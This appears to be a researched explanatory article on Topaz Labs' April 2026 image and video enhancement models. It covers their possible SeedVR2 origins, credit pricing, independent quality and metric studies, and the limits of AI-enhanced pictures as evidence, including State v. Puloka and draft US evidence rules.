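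### A file name from SeedVR2

The Wonder 2 log also contains a clue about where the model came from. When the program failed on 26 April, it was trying to load two files, "ema_7b_fp16.safetensors" and "ema_vae_fp16.safetensors". Both names appear in numz's collection of SeedVR2 files, except that the first has "seedvr2_" in front of it there.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, created SeedVR2. Its researchers named the VAE file *ema_vae.pth* in Wang's upload. The name in the log instead matches the version that volunteers converted for use on home computers. Topaz Labs may have started from that version, or made the same conversion and chosen the same name.

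Two matches in one program, including the model's size, make a connection with SeedVR2 likely. A connection would also fit a customer's separate conclusion that the Starlight Precise models are a refined version of SeedVR2. Coincidence is still possible, because every part of the names is a standard term. "Ema" stands for exponential moving average, a common way of smoothing weights during training, "fp16" means 16-bit numbers, and "safetensors" is a popular file format.

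The names don't show whether Topaz Labs used SeedVR2's weights unchanged, trained them further on its own pictures, or replaced them and kept only the names and the loading software. Further training seems the most likely for a company that trains its own models, but a log can't confirm it. If Topaz Labs did train the weights further, the same is probably true of some of the April models, since Denoise Max shares its underlying model with Wonder 2 and Wonder 3 is a further development of it.

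This would not be improper, because SeedVR2's Apache 2.0 licence allows companies to change the model and sell the result without publishing their own weights. They must include a copy of the licence and mark the files they changed. A licence notice for SeedVR2 in the program's folders, or a statement from Topaz Labs, would therefore be much stronger evidence than a file name. Comparing the contents of the two VAE files would also help, because a match could hardly be an accident.

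### Would customers have had to pay for each use?

Under Topaz Labs' pricing, customers would not have had to pay each time they enhanced a photograph without NeuroStream, contrary to Yang's argument in the company's press release. Topaz Photo's free cloud rendering had included the first Wonder model since September 2025, and in April the company also offered Wonder 3, Denoise Max and Super Focus 3 in the cloud. According to *Video Fast Pass*, the page where Topaz Labs sells credits, subscribers need none for images.

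Yang could reply that the company can afford to give away cloud rendering only because many customers use their own computers. This is plausible, since servers cost money, but Topaz Labs has not published the figures needed to check it.

Local rendering keeps pictures private and can handle larger files than cloud rendering. In late November 2026, Topaz Labs' *All Features* listed a cloud export limit of 32 megapixels on the standard Studio plan and 256 on Studio Pro. Doubling the width and height of a 24-megapixel photograph produces a 96-megapixel image, so a standard subscriber would have to enlarge it locally. Customers who render locally still need the internet, because Topaz Photo has to connect once a month to confirm the subscription.

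Licensing also limited local use. In September 2025, customers could run the first Wonder on their own computers only if they had a Pro subscription or "Founder" status, which the company gave to some existing customers. Other customers had to use the cloud, even if they had a powerful graphics card. According to Topaz Labs' *App & Collection Options*, Topaz Photo then cost $199 a year and the Pro version $599.

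Topaz Labs has since relaxed this rule. PhotoWorkout's *Topaz Photo Pro Review*, which covers version 1.4.1, still presents local Wonder models as a benefit of the Pro plan. But in November 2026, Topaz Labs listed Wonder 2 and 3 with unlimited local rendering under the standard Topaz Photo plan, at $39 a month, and restricted only the first Wonder to the cloud. The company also opened the local version of Starlight Precise 2.5 to all subscribers from the start. But it marked the local version of Starlight Fast 2, a quicker video model from the March update, as ["Pro Only"]. A reply in *Topaz Video 1.6.0* also lists local use of the other Starlight models among the benefits of Pro.

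Yang's argument works best for Starlight Precise 2.5. Rendering video in the cloud costs credits, which owners of a suitable card can avoid by using NeuroStream. But NeuroStream doesn't help with Astra 2, the other video model in the release. Topaz Labs describes the Astra family as resource-intensive and available only in the cloud, so customers have to pay for each use once they have spent any credits in their plan. According to Dallas Innovates, Yang said before the release that all the company's cloud models would become available locally over the following months. Astra 2 is still cloud-only, as is Wonder 4, a later image model.

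### What a ten-second clip costs

Topaz Labs prices a video in credits by dividing its number of frames by the model's rate and rounding up to a whole credit. A ten-second clip at 24 frames per second has 240 frames. *Generative Upscaling* gives the 4K rate for Starlight Precise 2.6, the successor to 2.5, as 11.9179 frames per credit, so the clip costs 21 credits. It costs 40 credits with Astra 2, which processes 6 frames per credit, and 56 with Astra 1, which processes 4.3.

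The dollar price depends on how the customer buys the credits. The first and last rows use Topaz Labs' prices from April 2026, and the middle row uses a plan from late November.

| How the customer buys credits | Starlight (21 credits) | Astra 2 (40 credits) | Astra 1 (56 credits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time packs of 20 for $5 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $15.00 |
| Web video plan, 200 credits for $29 a month | $3.05 | $5.80 | $8.12 |
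| Largest monthly pack, 3,000 credits for $199.99 | $1.40 | $2.67 | $3.73 |

The first row counts whole packs. A Starlight clip costs as much as an Astra 2 clip in that row because it needs one credit more than a single pack contains. The lower rows count only the value of the credits used, so a customer who leaves some of the month's credits unused pays more per clip.

These calculations assume that the developer rates also apply to credits for the company's applications. Topaz Labs' example of 150 credits for a minute of 4K video at 30 frames per second supports this, since Starlight's rate gives 152. The company also lists only 24 credits for a minute at 24 frames per second, which is so much lower that it must be a mistake or refer to a different model.

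Occasional users may not pay anything extra, because the monthly credits in the standard Studio plan cover 14 such clips with Starlight. A subscription to Topaz Video alone includes 25 credits, which is enough for one clip with Starlight but not for one with Astra 2.

Local rendering saves much more on a long film. Ninety minutes at 24 frames per second is 129,600 frames, or 10,875 credits at Starlight's rate. Those credits would cost about $725 at the lowest price in the table. On a customer's own computer, the film would take two and a half days at 0.6 frames per second and ten days at 0.15, before the speed-up in May. If the computer draws 600 watts and electricity costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power comes to between $6 and $24. The cloud is much faster. In an example by Topaz Labs, a job took 22 minutes on its servers and 2 hours and 34 minutes on an RTX 4090.

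## What tests show about quality

Enhancing a 90-minute film can take days or cost hundreds of dollars, so it matters how much better the result is. "Better" can mean closer to the real scene, more like real footage, or more pleasing to viewers, and a picture can improve in one of these ways while getting worse in another.

Göring, Merten and Raake (2025), in *Appeal prediction for AI up-scaled Images*, shrank 136 photographs to a half and a quarter of their height, then enlarged them with five methods, all older than the April models. They asked 55 people online to rate how appealing the results and the originals were. An upscaled version was rated higher than the original for 74 percent of the photographs at 2× and 40 percent at 4×. No upscaled image can be more faithful than the original, so the higher ratings must reflect something other than fidelity. Some are probably due to chance,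 since each picture had only about 15 ratings and the count apparently uses the best of the five methods. On average, people rated the originals highest.

### Scores and viewers

To measure fidelity, developers usually damage a copy of a good picture, enhance it and compare the result with the original. PSNR compares the two pixel by pixel. Netflix's VMAF combines several comparisons to predict how viewers would rate a video. LPIPS runs both pictures through a neural network and compares the network's intermediate results, so it tolerates small differences in texture better than PSNR does.

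Programs that need no original, such as MUSIQ, can rate only how good a picture looks, and they don't do that very well. In *How far have we gone in Generative Image Restoration?*, Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 56 people score 7,080 pictures from 20 models. The correlation between people's overall scores and those from six such programs ranged from 0.16 to 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

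A single score also doesn't show why a picture is bad. Yin and colleagues had people rate detail from −3 (far too little) to +3 (far too much), with 0 as the ideal. Most models still left pictures too smooth. Diffusion models came closest to the ideal on average but sometimes added too much detail, such as coarse skin or extra railings in a street, which the older types of model never did. Nearly all results for animal fur and cartoons were acceptable, but most results for small faces, crowds, hands and text were not.

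General AI models may judge video quality better than specialised programs do. *VQ-Jarvis* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 100 pairs of restored videos. Q-Insight, a program for judging visual quality, agreed with human experts on only 56 percent of the pairs, when chance alone would give about 50 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed on 78 percent and GPT-4o on 76 percent.

Human panels can measure any of the three kinds of quality, depending on what viewers see and are asked. But developers run most panels to test their own models, and the results conflict. In a test by Zhuang and colleagues, the non-generative model RealViformer came last of five, 45 percentage points behind the smaller version of their own FlashVSR. In *Harnessing Image Diffusion Prior for Photo-Realistic Video Restoration* (2026), 100 people rated RealViformer about level with the generative models. In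 both tests, the paper's new model came first.

### The Ilmenau and Aachen study

*How Accurate are Video Quality Models for Diffusion-Based Video Super-Resolution?* (Herb, Göring and colleagues, May 2026) includes two Topaz Labs models in its test. Researchers at the Technical University of Ilmenau and RWTH Aachen University in Germany ran the test, and none of the models' developers did.

The test used six 4K clips, each 8 to 10 seconds long, shrunk to 720p and 360p. Each clip had three versions at each size: one uncompressed, one compressed with AV1 (a widely used video format), and one compressed with DCVC-RT (a newer format that uses a neural network). Six methods then enlarged each of these 36 degraded clips to 4K, for a total of 222 clips including the six originals.

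Thirty-two students and university employees watched all 222 clips in random order on a 43-inch 4K screen and rated each from 1 to 5. They sat about 80 centimetres away, close enough to notice fine detail. The researchers excluded four people whose ratings agreed too little with the average, which left 28.

| Method | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SeedVR2 (7B) | Open diffusion model | Joint best, preserved small textures well |
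| DOVE | Open diffusion model | Joint best, slightly smoother than SeedVR2 |
| Starlight Mini | Topaz Labs diffusion model | Joint best, steady, usually slightly less detailed than SeedVR2 |
| Rhea | Older type of Topaz Labs model | Most stable, but recovered less detail |
| Lanczos | Fixed formula | Baseline for the comparison |
| SCST | Open diffusion model | Worst, with oversharpening and flicker |

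None of the top three was significantly better than the others across all the settings. A customer could therefore have got similar quality from a free model. However, the researchers had to modify the software for SeedVR2 and DOVE, and they ran both on a data-centre graphics card with 40 GB of memory. Even on that card, SCST could process only eight frames at a time, which probably caused much of its flicker.

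Viewers rated each clip without the original beside it, so the ratings measure how good the clips looked. A clip may not have lost points for a face that was sharp but didn't match the original.

The benefit depended heavily on the source. The table compares the newer methods with Lanczos, in points on the five-point scale.

| Source | Improvement over Lanczos |
|---|---|
| Compressed 360p, complex movement | Less than 0.5 |
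| 360p in AV1, simpler movement | More than 1 |
| 360p in DCVC-RT, simpler movement | Smaller than with AV1 |
| Compressed 720p | Much larger with AV1 than with DCVC-RT |
| Uncompressed | Largest |

Small, compressed clips with a lot of movement, such as an old phone video of a football match, improved least. The researchers suggest that AV1 clips may have improved more because developers usually train upscalers on conventionally compressed video.

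Several methods scored as well as or better than the 4K originals when upscaling from uncompressed 720p. Plain Lanczos upscaling also scored about as well as the original on three of the six clips, which makes that result less impressive. The researchers think viewers had used most of the rating scale on much worse clips, so there was little room left to separate the good ones.

### Why the automatic scores failed

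The study mainly tested whether automatic measures could replace viewers. The researchers checked how well each measure ranked the versions of a single clip, which is what someone choosing an upscaler needs, and how well it ranked all the clips together. The table gives the correlations with the viewers' ratings.

| Measure | Needs the original? | Within one clip | Across all clips |
|---|---|---|---|
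| PSNR | Yes | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| VMAF | Yes | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| LPIPS | Yes | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| CVQA-FR | Yes | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| FasterVQA | No | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| MUSIQ | No | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Q-Align | No | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Some of the errors came from Starlight Mini shifting parts of the picture slightly. Viewers can't notice this without the original, but it can ruin a pixel-by-pixel comparison. Suppose the original has stripes one pixel wide, with brightness alternating between 50 and 150. If an upscaler draws them perfectly but one pixel too far to the left, every pixel is wrong by 100, and the average squared error is 10,000. A flat grey area with a brightness of 100 and no stripes has an average squared error of 2,500. The grey area's PSNR would therefore be 6 dB higher.

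VMAF was especially sensitive to the shift. When Herb and colleagues left out Starlight Mini, VMAF's correlation within a clip rose from 0.64 to 0.83. Some measures allow for small shifts. One is ERQA, which Moscow State University (MSU) developed to compare edges.

Measures that don't use an original avoid this problem, but they tended to score oversharpened images too highly. Excluding SCST raised MUSIQ's correlation from 0.48 to 0.73. In general, these measures overrated the newer methods, while measures that compare with the original underrated them.

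Herb and colleagues conclude that none of the measures can replace viewers. LPIPS is useful for ranking versions of one clip, but it was biased toward some methods. In Ryou and colleagues' study of still images, its scores barely correlated with people's ratings of hallucination, so a measure that predicts well which version people like can still be bad at detecting invented detail.

Choosing outputs by an automatic score can also make other faults worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a system that always picked the restored video with the highest score on DOVER, another measure that works without the original video. On one of two test sets, the videos it picked flickered more than those from any of the four individual models it was compared with.

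### What carries over to the April models

Herb and colleagues used version 7.1.0 of Topaz Labs' video program, from 2025. Starlight Precise 2.5 is newer than Starlight Mini and may beat SeedVR2, which Mini only tied, but the study can't show whether it does. The study's clips also came from cameras and an animated film, whereas Topaz Labs designed Precise 2.5 mainly for AI-generated video. The study provides even less evidence about Astra 2, which is designed to add detail, and none about the four image models.

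The problems with automatic scores are likely to affect the April models too, because any generative model can produce the added texture, oversharpening and small shifts that cause them. A high MUSIQ or VMAF score for one of these models would therefore be weak evidence of quality. The source should also affect results in roughly the same way, because even a better model has little to work from in a small, heavily compressed clip.

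The closest evidence on the image models is the study by Yin and colleagues, which included no Topaz Labs models. The models it tested scored lowest on motion blur, old film, low light and surveillance footage. Low light is a main use of Denoise Max, and Super Focus 3 was made for severe blur. Both may be better than the models in the study, but customers' hardest pictures will probably come out worse than the examples on a product page.

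### Has anyone tested the six?

No independent benchmark or blind viewing test of any of the six models has been found. MSU's *Video Upscalers Benchmark* (2022) uses a suitable method, in which more than 3,700 people chose between paired results from 41 upscalers. But its last listed update was in April 2023, three years before the release.

The closest thing to an independent test is a review by ProVideo Coalition, a site for film and video professionals. One reviewer ran four clips through Topaz Labs' video models and knew which model had produced each result.

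- On a 320×240 copy of an 8 mm film, Astra and Starlight Precise did best. Astra produced a fair likeness of the lead actor but did much worse with another man in the background.
- On poor 720p footage of a puppet show, Astra handled the text very well and invented little. The reviewer had set its creativity to the minimum.
- On a fairly good beach scene, Astra looked "a bit fake", and Precise drew the waves well but left severe blocks in the sky. The reviewer preferred Proteus, a much older and cheaper model.
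- On an advertisement, Astra 2 did well overall but had "completely made up" a statue on a clock. The reviewer noticed this only in a still frame.

Four clips and one opinion aren't enough to rank the models, but the review shows that the newest model isn't always the best choice, especially for footage that is already good. The statue also shows why a test needs both moving video and still frames. A viewer of the advertisement would probably have rated the clock highly.

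The reviewer got worse results from SeedVR2 than from the Topaz Labs models, but had lowered SeedVR2's quality settings so it would run on a home graphics card. This could explain the difference from the German study, where SeedVR2 ran on a much larger card. In informal comparisons, people disagree even about the same clips. In the forum thread *SLS vs. SLM vs. SeedVR2 vs. FlashVSR Comparison*, one user ranked SeedVR2 first and Starlight last, while another liked Starlight Mini best.

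### The company's own comparisons

Topaz Labs publishes before-and-after pictures in which its models' output looks cleaner or sharper than the input. These pictures can't show whether the new detail is accurate, because the "before" picture is the damaged file and there is no undamaged image of the scene for comparison. The company also chooses the examples, so a model that did well on one picture in ten would still look excellent on a page of its ten best results out of 100.

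Comparing an enhanced image only with the damaged original doesn't show whether the enhancement is accurate. Topaz Labs' *Best Image Denoising in 2026* describes a test of five online denoisers on a noisy photograph of a wren. It reports that Denoise Max kept 111 percent of the detail, compared with 74 to 86 percent for the others. "Detail" here means the amount of fine texture in the feathers and wood, relative to the noisy original. Noise also counts as fine texture, so if it made up 30 percent of the texture in the original, a perfect denoiser would score 70 percent. Denoise Max's output had more fine texture than the noisy file. The company says that texture was "slightly rebuilt", but the measure can't show whether the new texture matches the bird.

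According to the text, Denoise Max removed the grain from the background "completely", but the figure in the table is 79 percent, the second lowest of the five tools. Picsart removed 98 percent and PixelBin 100 percent. Topaz Labs argues that those tools also smoothed away real detail. That may be true, but checking it would require a clean photograph of the same wren.

Topaz Labs' *Best Video Upscalers in 2026* compares the company's Astra application with two competitors on two clips and concludes that Astra won "by a clear margin". The company judged the results mainly from paused frames, which can't show flicker. The page says the company enlarged both clips to 4K, but later says that Astra's output was 1080p and a competitor's was 4K.

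### A test that could settle it

A fair test needs pairs of pictures in which one is damaged and the other shows the true scene. For Denoise Max, a photographer could take the same picture from a tripod at high and low ISO. For Super Focus 3, one picture could be out of focus and the other sharp. For the two upscalers, close-ups can show the real detail, as in the UltraZoom test by Ma and colleagues. For video, the tester could shrink and compress good 4K footage or high-resolution AI-generated clips and use the originals for comparison.

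The tester should draw the pictures at random from a large collection, with enough faces, hands, crowds and text to expose the usual failures, and compare each April model with its predecessor, a good open model and a plain enlargement. The tester should also fix the settings in advance, because someone who tried several could pick the ones that favoured a particular model. When Yin and colleagues changed the settings of one diffusion model, its average score rose from 2.59 to 2.82 on hands and feet but fell from 2.40 to 1.80 on aerial views. Topaz Labs has changed models without changing their names, so the tester should record the date and whether each model ran locally or in the cloud.

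*Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space* (2026) describes a good procedure for the viewing panel. Each person sees the damaged picture and the original above two unlabeled results in random order, and picks the better result or calls it a tie. Three hidden trials include a plain enlargement that should clearly lose. The researchers exclude anyone who gets more than one of these trials wrong or typically answers in under three seconds, and they set both rules before collecting votes.

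In that procedure, people judge accuracy and natural appearance together, so the votes don't show which decided the result. *One-Step Diffusion Transformer for Controllable Real-World Image Super-Resolution* (2025) asks about them separately and shows viewers the true picture. *Bird-SR* (2026) also asks two questions but shows only the damaged picture, so viewers can't check the new detail. It is probably best to ask which result looks more real before showing the true picture, and which is more accurate afterwards. For lettering, the tester could ask people to type what they read and count the errors. For faces, people could try to pick the right person from several photographs.

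The panel also has to be large enough. If two models are equally good, 100 independent votes will usually give each of them between 40 and 60 percent, so a 56 to 44 result could easily be chance. With 1,000 votes, the range narrows to about 47 to 53. Votes on the same picture aren't fully independent, so adding pictures helps more than collecting more votes on the same ones.

MSU's *Subjective QRS Benchmark* (2026) ranks video restoration methods by human preference on 1,000 source clips, and anyone can submit results. Submitting results from Starlight Precise 2.5 would show whether people prefer it to other models, but measuring its fidelity would still require comparing its output with the originals.

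## When an enhanced picture can serve as a record

Tests with known originals measure how often a model makes mistakes. But someone who needs to know what happened in a particular picture usually has no such original, so they have to decide how far to trust the enhanced copy.

### The argument against trusting the output

The argument has three premises:

1. A picture is a record of a detail only if the detail depends on what was in front of the camera, so that a different scene would have produced a different picture.
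2. Generative enhancement adds detail that depends on the model's training pictures.
3. A viewer can't tell from the output which details came from the camera and which from the model.

If all three are true, the output alone is not evidence of its fine detail.

Investigators use police sketches even though they depend on a witness's memory and an artist's habits, which seems to contradict the first premise. But nobody mistakes a pencil drawing for a photograph, and a lawyer can question the witness. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the US federal rules of evidence, points out that nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

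Enhancement can make the evidence in a picture easier to see, but it can't add any, even if the model has learned about faces from millions of examples. That general knowledge can be useful, just as a doctor's knowledge from other patients helps in reading an X-ray, and the blurred input limits what the model can draw. But general knowledge can't decide between particular people. Suppose a still would look the same whether Ann or Beth had stood in front of the camera. The model receives only the still, so it is equally likely to draw any given face in either case. If the output looks like Ann, the odds that it was Ann are the same as they were before the enhancement.

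Viewers can sometimes recognise an enhanced picture by its flaws, which one could raise as an objection to the third premise. *When AI Invents the Pixels*, Resch's guide for defence lawyers, lists signs such as waxy skin, glasses that merge with a face, and tattoos or logos that change shape between frames. Resch also warns that subtle processing may leave no visible trace.

Experiments suggest that people are poor judges of whether a picture is authentic. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts as authentic or AI-generated. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), accuracy was at chance for images and below chance for video, and legal training didn't help. The study didn't include enhanced photographs, which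 are probably harder to judge because most of the picture is genuine and the viewer has to find the parts that aren't.

Detection software hasn't solved the problem either. Maura Grossman co-directs a Canadian project that combines the results of several detection programs by vote. In *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (Loriggio, 2026), she said that in both real situations where she had tried it, the results conflicted too much to be useful. Even a perfect detector of this kind would establish only that someone had used AI on a picture, not which details, such as eyelashes, were real.

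The conclusion applies only to fine detail. An enhanced still may correctly show two people standing beside a red car. But the original shows that too, so it can serve as the record and the enhanced copy as an illustration.

### State v. Puloka

A Washington State court considered Topaz software in 2024, in *State v. Puloka*. The defendant, charged with killing three people at a sports bar, said he had fired in self-defence. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone. The clip was blurred and low-resolution, so the defence hired Brian Racherbaeumer, a videographer and filmmaker, to improve it. KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video in Des Moines sports bar* reports that he enhanced seven videos in all.

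Racherbaeumer ran the clip through Topaz Video AI and then through Adobe's editing program Premiere Pro. He did this before Topaz Labs released its first Starlight model in 2025, so he used an older type of model than the two in the April release. He testified that the software added sharpness and definition and smoothed edges. He had no forensic training and didn't know which videos Topaz Labs had used to train its models or whether the models used generative AI.

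The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst. According to Casebriefsco's *State v. Puloka*, he testified that the enhanced frames had about 16 times as many pixels as the originals, and that objects had not kept their shape and colour. The processing had also removed compression traces that analysts use to tell which frames the phone stored whole and which it predicted from neighbouring frames.

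The number of pixels is the weakest of these points, although Resch recommends it for cross-examination. Any program that enlarges a frame that much has to fill in most of the pixels, even if it uses "nearest neighbour", a method Fredericks approved of, which repeats each original pixel. But anyone can repeat a nearest-neighbour enlargement in another program, get the same result, and shrink it back to the original. The changed shapes and colours are a much better reason to distrust the Topaz version.

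The judge excluded the video on 29 March 2024. Under the *Frye* test, Washington courts admit evidence from a new technique only if the relevant scientific community generally accepts the technique. Many video producers use Topaz software, but the judge decided that the relevant community was forensic video analysts, who had not reviewed the software and could not reproduce its results.

The judge also found the enhanced video unreliable as expert evidence and more likely to confuse the jury than to help it. The judge wrote that the video "does not show with integrity what actually happened". SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) also quotes a concern that it would lead to "a muddling of eyewitness testimony". The jury saw the original clip and convicted the defendant.

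Topaz Labs or independent researchers could answer some of the judge's objections by publishing tests and error rates, but not the objection that the software adds things the camera didn't record. A trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but according to Resch, no published US decision had approved generative enhancement of trial video by December 2025.

### Courts and evidence rules since 2025

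More than 80 percent of US court cases rely to some degree on video, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Deepfakes and AI in the courtroom* (2025), which describes a report calling for clearer guidelines. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has worked on two drafts that could affect enhanced pictures.

Under draft Rule 707, AI output offered without an expert would have to meet the same reliability standard as expert testimony. The party offering it would have to give notice and would normally need an expert to explain how the system works. If nobody can explain that, courts should usually exclude the output, according to the committee's note, unless validation studies show a low error rate. Without independent tests, the April models would have little chance of qualifying for that exception.

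Draft Rule 901(c) deals with deepfakes. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item "in whole or in part" would first have to present some evidence of it. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The words "in part" might cover a still that someone had run through Wonder 3 without disclosing it, but the committee wrote the draft with outright fakes in mind.

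Neither rule is in force. In May 2026, the committee postponed both until it could hear from technology experts. It noted that few courts had dealt with deepfakes. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a challenge involving them, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* later described officials as close to shelving the project.

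Legal scholars disagree about how much this matters. Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School argues that existing rules are mostly enough, because experts must already show that their AI tools are reliable. He sees a gap in the rules when non-experts testify about AI output, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Wang, Cerrone and Sevier want a rule that also covers evidence "materially altered by AI", which would suit enhanced pictures better than the committee's draft.

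In October 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council advised judges assessing enhanced evidence to ask whether the original is available, whether the enhancement improved clarity or filled in missing information, and whether it could have changed faces or words. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, stresses that the guidance doesn't bind courts. Denoise Max fills in missing information, since Topaz Labs offers it for that purpose.

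### Faces that weren't there

The public can do harm with enhanced pictures long before a court sees them, and most never reach one. In September 2025, the FBI released blurred pictures of a man wanted for the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. People soon posted AI-sharpened versions, including one that gave him a different shirt and a much heavier chin. A Utah sheriff's office shared a sharpened version and later added that it appeared to be AI-enhanced.

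In January 2026, a masked immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. People used AI to "remove" the mask from a still of the officer and shared the resulting face. Strangers then accused men who had nothing to do with the shooting. The mask had hidden the lower half of the officer's face, so that half of the AI picture was made up. The untouched recordings were far more useful. News outlets compared footage from several bystanders and the officer frame by frame (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026).

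In both cases, people used general AI tools such as the chatbot Grok, which will redraw a face on request. Wonder 3 is meant to stay closer to its input, but it also can't recover a face that isn't in the picture.

### What news agencies and contests allow

The Associated Press, one of the largest news agencies, allows its photographers to crop pictures and make modest adjustments to tone. Its 2023 guidance on generative AI forbids staff from using the technology to add or remove anything in a photograph. Using a model that draws new eyelashes would break that rule, even if the eyelashes matched the person's real ones.

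The 2025 rules of World Press Photo, a leading news photography contest, were more detailed. They allowed AI tools such as denoising if the tools didn't add new information or remove what the camera had captured. They banned AI enlargement and named Topaz Photo AI, the predecessor of Topaz Photo, as an example. Under these rules, an ordinary denoiser may be acceptable, but Denoise Max is not, because it adds detail. High Fidelity 3 would also be banned, even though Topaz Labs classes it as non-generative.

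### Originals and labels

Keeping the original file takes very little effort and makes every other check possible. It also helps rebut false claims that a genuine picture is fake, a tactic that Lee, following the Canadian guidance, calls the "liar's dividend". The owner should store an untouched copy with a note of the model, settings and date.

With disclosure, viewers know that they need to look at the original. "Enhanced" is a poor caption because it could mean a brighter picture or a new face. A caption such as "AI added detail to the face; original available" is much more useful.

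A provenance label can carry such information inside the file. The best-known standard, Content Credentials, lets cameras and editing programs attach a signed list of what they did to a picture. If someone later changes the file without updating the list, the signature no longer matches. But a screenshot doesn't include the label, and some websites remove it, so a missing label doesn't show whether a picture was edited.

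It is unclear whether Topaz Labs' applications write these labels. A customer who needs one can check by opening an exported file in a Content Credentials viewer. Adobe helped create the standard, so its purchase of Topaz Labs makes support more likely.

An accurate label can also mislead. If a phone adds a made-up letter to a number plate before saving the photograph, labelling the picture as straight from the camera can still be accurate.

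### Undoing what the camera added

*Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy for phones whose cameras use generative AI. In the paper's examples, AI zoom changes the letters R and M on a plate to A and N, and the word "mail" to "mall", while brightening a dark picture makes a QR code unreadable.

The phone briefly holds both the picture from before the AI step and the finished one. The method trains a tiny network to calculate the difference between them, pixel by pixel, and stores the network in the photograph's file. Anyone can later recover the earlier version by running the finished picture through the network and subtracting the result. The network takes up 180 KB, a small part of a typical photograph's file size.

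Masud and colleagues compared this with a much larger network that used only the finished picture. The table gives the accuracy of the recovered pictures in PSNR, where higher is better.

| AI step to undo | With stored network | From the finished picture alone |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarging ordinary pictures | 32.96 dB | 32.25 dB |
| Enlarging text | 31.26 dB | 27.22 dB |
| Brightening dark pictures | 36.34 dB | 23.04 dB |

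The stored network helps most when many different originals could have produced the same enhanced picture. For example, nobody can tell how dark an original was from the brightened version alone.

The recovery is only approximate. At 33 dB, the typical error is about six brightness levels out of 255, which could matter for a faint letter. Masud and colleagues didn't test the method on a phone, and preparing the network took about three seconds on a data-centre graphics card. They left it to others to protect the stored data from tampering. The recovered picture is "authentic" only in that it predates the AI step, so a plate the lens couldn't resolve is still a blur.

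The method needs both the original and the enhanced version, so it can't be used on an enhanced picture whose original has already been deleted. Topaz Photo has both versions while it runs, so Topaz Labs could in principle add something similar. For its customers, though, keeping the original is simpler and exact.

### A portrait, a bird and a burglar

A family that runs a blurry portrait of a grandmother through Super Focus 3 mainly wants a picture they enjoy looking at. People who knew her can check the likeness, but in fifty years nobody will be able to, and her descendants may assume the enhanced face is accurate. The family should keep the original scan with the enhanced copy and write on the back of any print that AI added detail.

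For a wildlife contest, the picture has to show the animal that was there. Denoise Max might clean up the feathers in a noisy picture of a rare warbler, but it may also draw the wing bar of a more common bird, and a wing bar can distinguish one species from another. Contest rules differ, so entrants should read them first. Unless the rules clearly allow generative tools, it is safest to use RAW Denoise or another ordinary denoiser, leave the picture at its original size and have the RAW file ready for the judges.

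A security-camera still calls for the most caution, because the person in it may be a stranger and a mistake could send someone to prison. The shop owner should export the recording in its original format, and an analyst can brighten it or enlarge it with nearest-neighbour scaling. That may be enough to show the burglar's clothing, build and direction of escape. Wonder 3 could turn a face 15 pixels wide into a sharp portrait, but the portrait may not look like the burglar. The owner shouldn't show it to witnesses, even as a lead, because they may remember the invented face and sincerely identify the wrong person.

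## Whether it was the largest release, and what replaced it

Topaz Labs called the April launch its largest single release of AI models, but one it made less than five months earlier may well have been larger.

### Counting the models

Topaz Labs regularly bundles new models, features and fixes into named updates. In the table, headline models are those the company lists as "key models", except for April, where they are the six in the press release.

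| Update | The company's own count | Headline models |
|---|---|---|
| Realism, December 2025 | Over 20 models, features and updates | 5 entries, one of which covers two models |
| Fidelity, January 2026 | 11 models and updates | 3 |
| Precision, March 2026 | 4 models and 9 improvements | 5 |
| Next-Gen, April 2026 | 6 models | 6 |

The company's totals for December and January include much more than models. The 11 items in Topaz Labs' *The Fidelity Update* (2026) are three headline models, two additions to Topaz Photo, and six smaller changes, such as a new layout for a list of files. In February, the company reused the same 11 items for *The Local Update* (2026) to promote a version of Wonder 2 that runs on customers' own computers.

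December's release is still larger than April's if only models are counted. Topaz Labs' headline list for December had six, if Portrait and Wildlife, two sharpening models that share an entry, count separately. The company also announced Face Detailer and five other models for developers, including ones that add colour to black-and-white pictures and video, which brings the total to 12. Five of the April models are new versions of older ones, so it's fair to count December's new versions too. Adding Adjust Lighting 3 and Dust & Scratch 2 makes 14. One or two of these may be the same model under different names, but December had about twice as many as April.

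The claim that April's release was the largest therefore holds only when counting headline models, and only if Portrait and Wildlife are one model and Starlight Precise 2.5 was new in April. On that count, April had six models and December had five. If one of those two assumptions is wrong, the releases tie, and if both are wrong, December's was larger. Topaz Labs has released models since 2018, so an older update may have had more than six.

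The March figures differ even within one press release. Topaz Labs announced four new models, but Suraj Raghuraman, who heads its AI engine work, counted five. The fifth may be True Resolution Detection, which recognises pictures that have already been enlarged. Topaz Labs' *Precision Update* includes it among the five key models.

The March release was bigger for developers than the April one. On 26 March, Topaz Labs added five models to its API and opened ten that had been limited to large business customers. Two models are on both lists, so ordinary developers gained 13, compared with six in April. Raghuraman had good reason to call March "the largest release yet for our API users".

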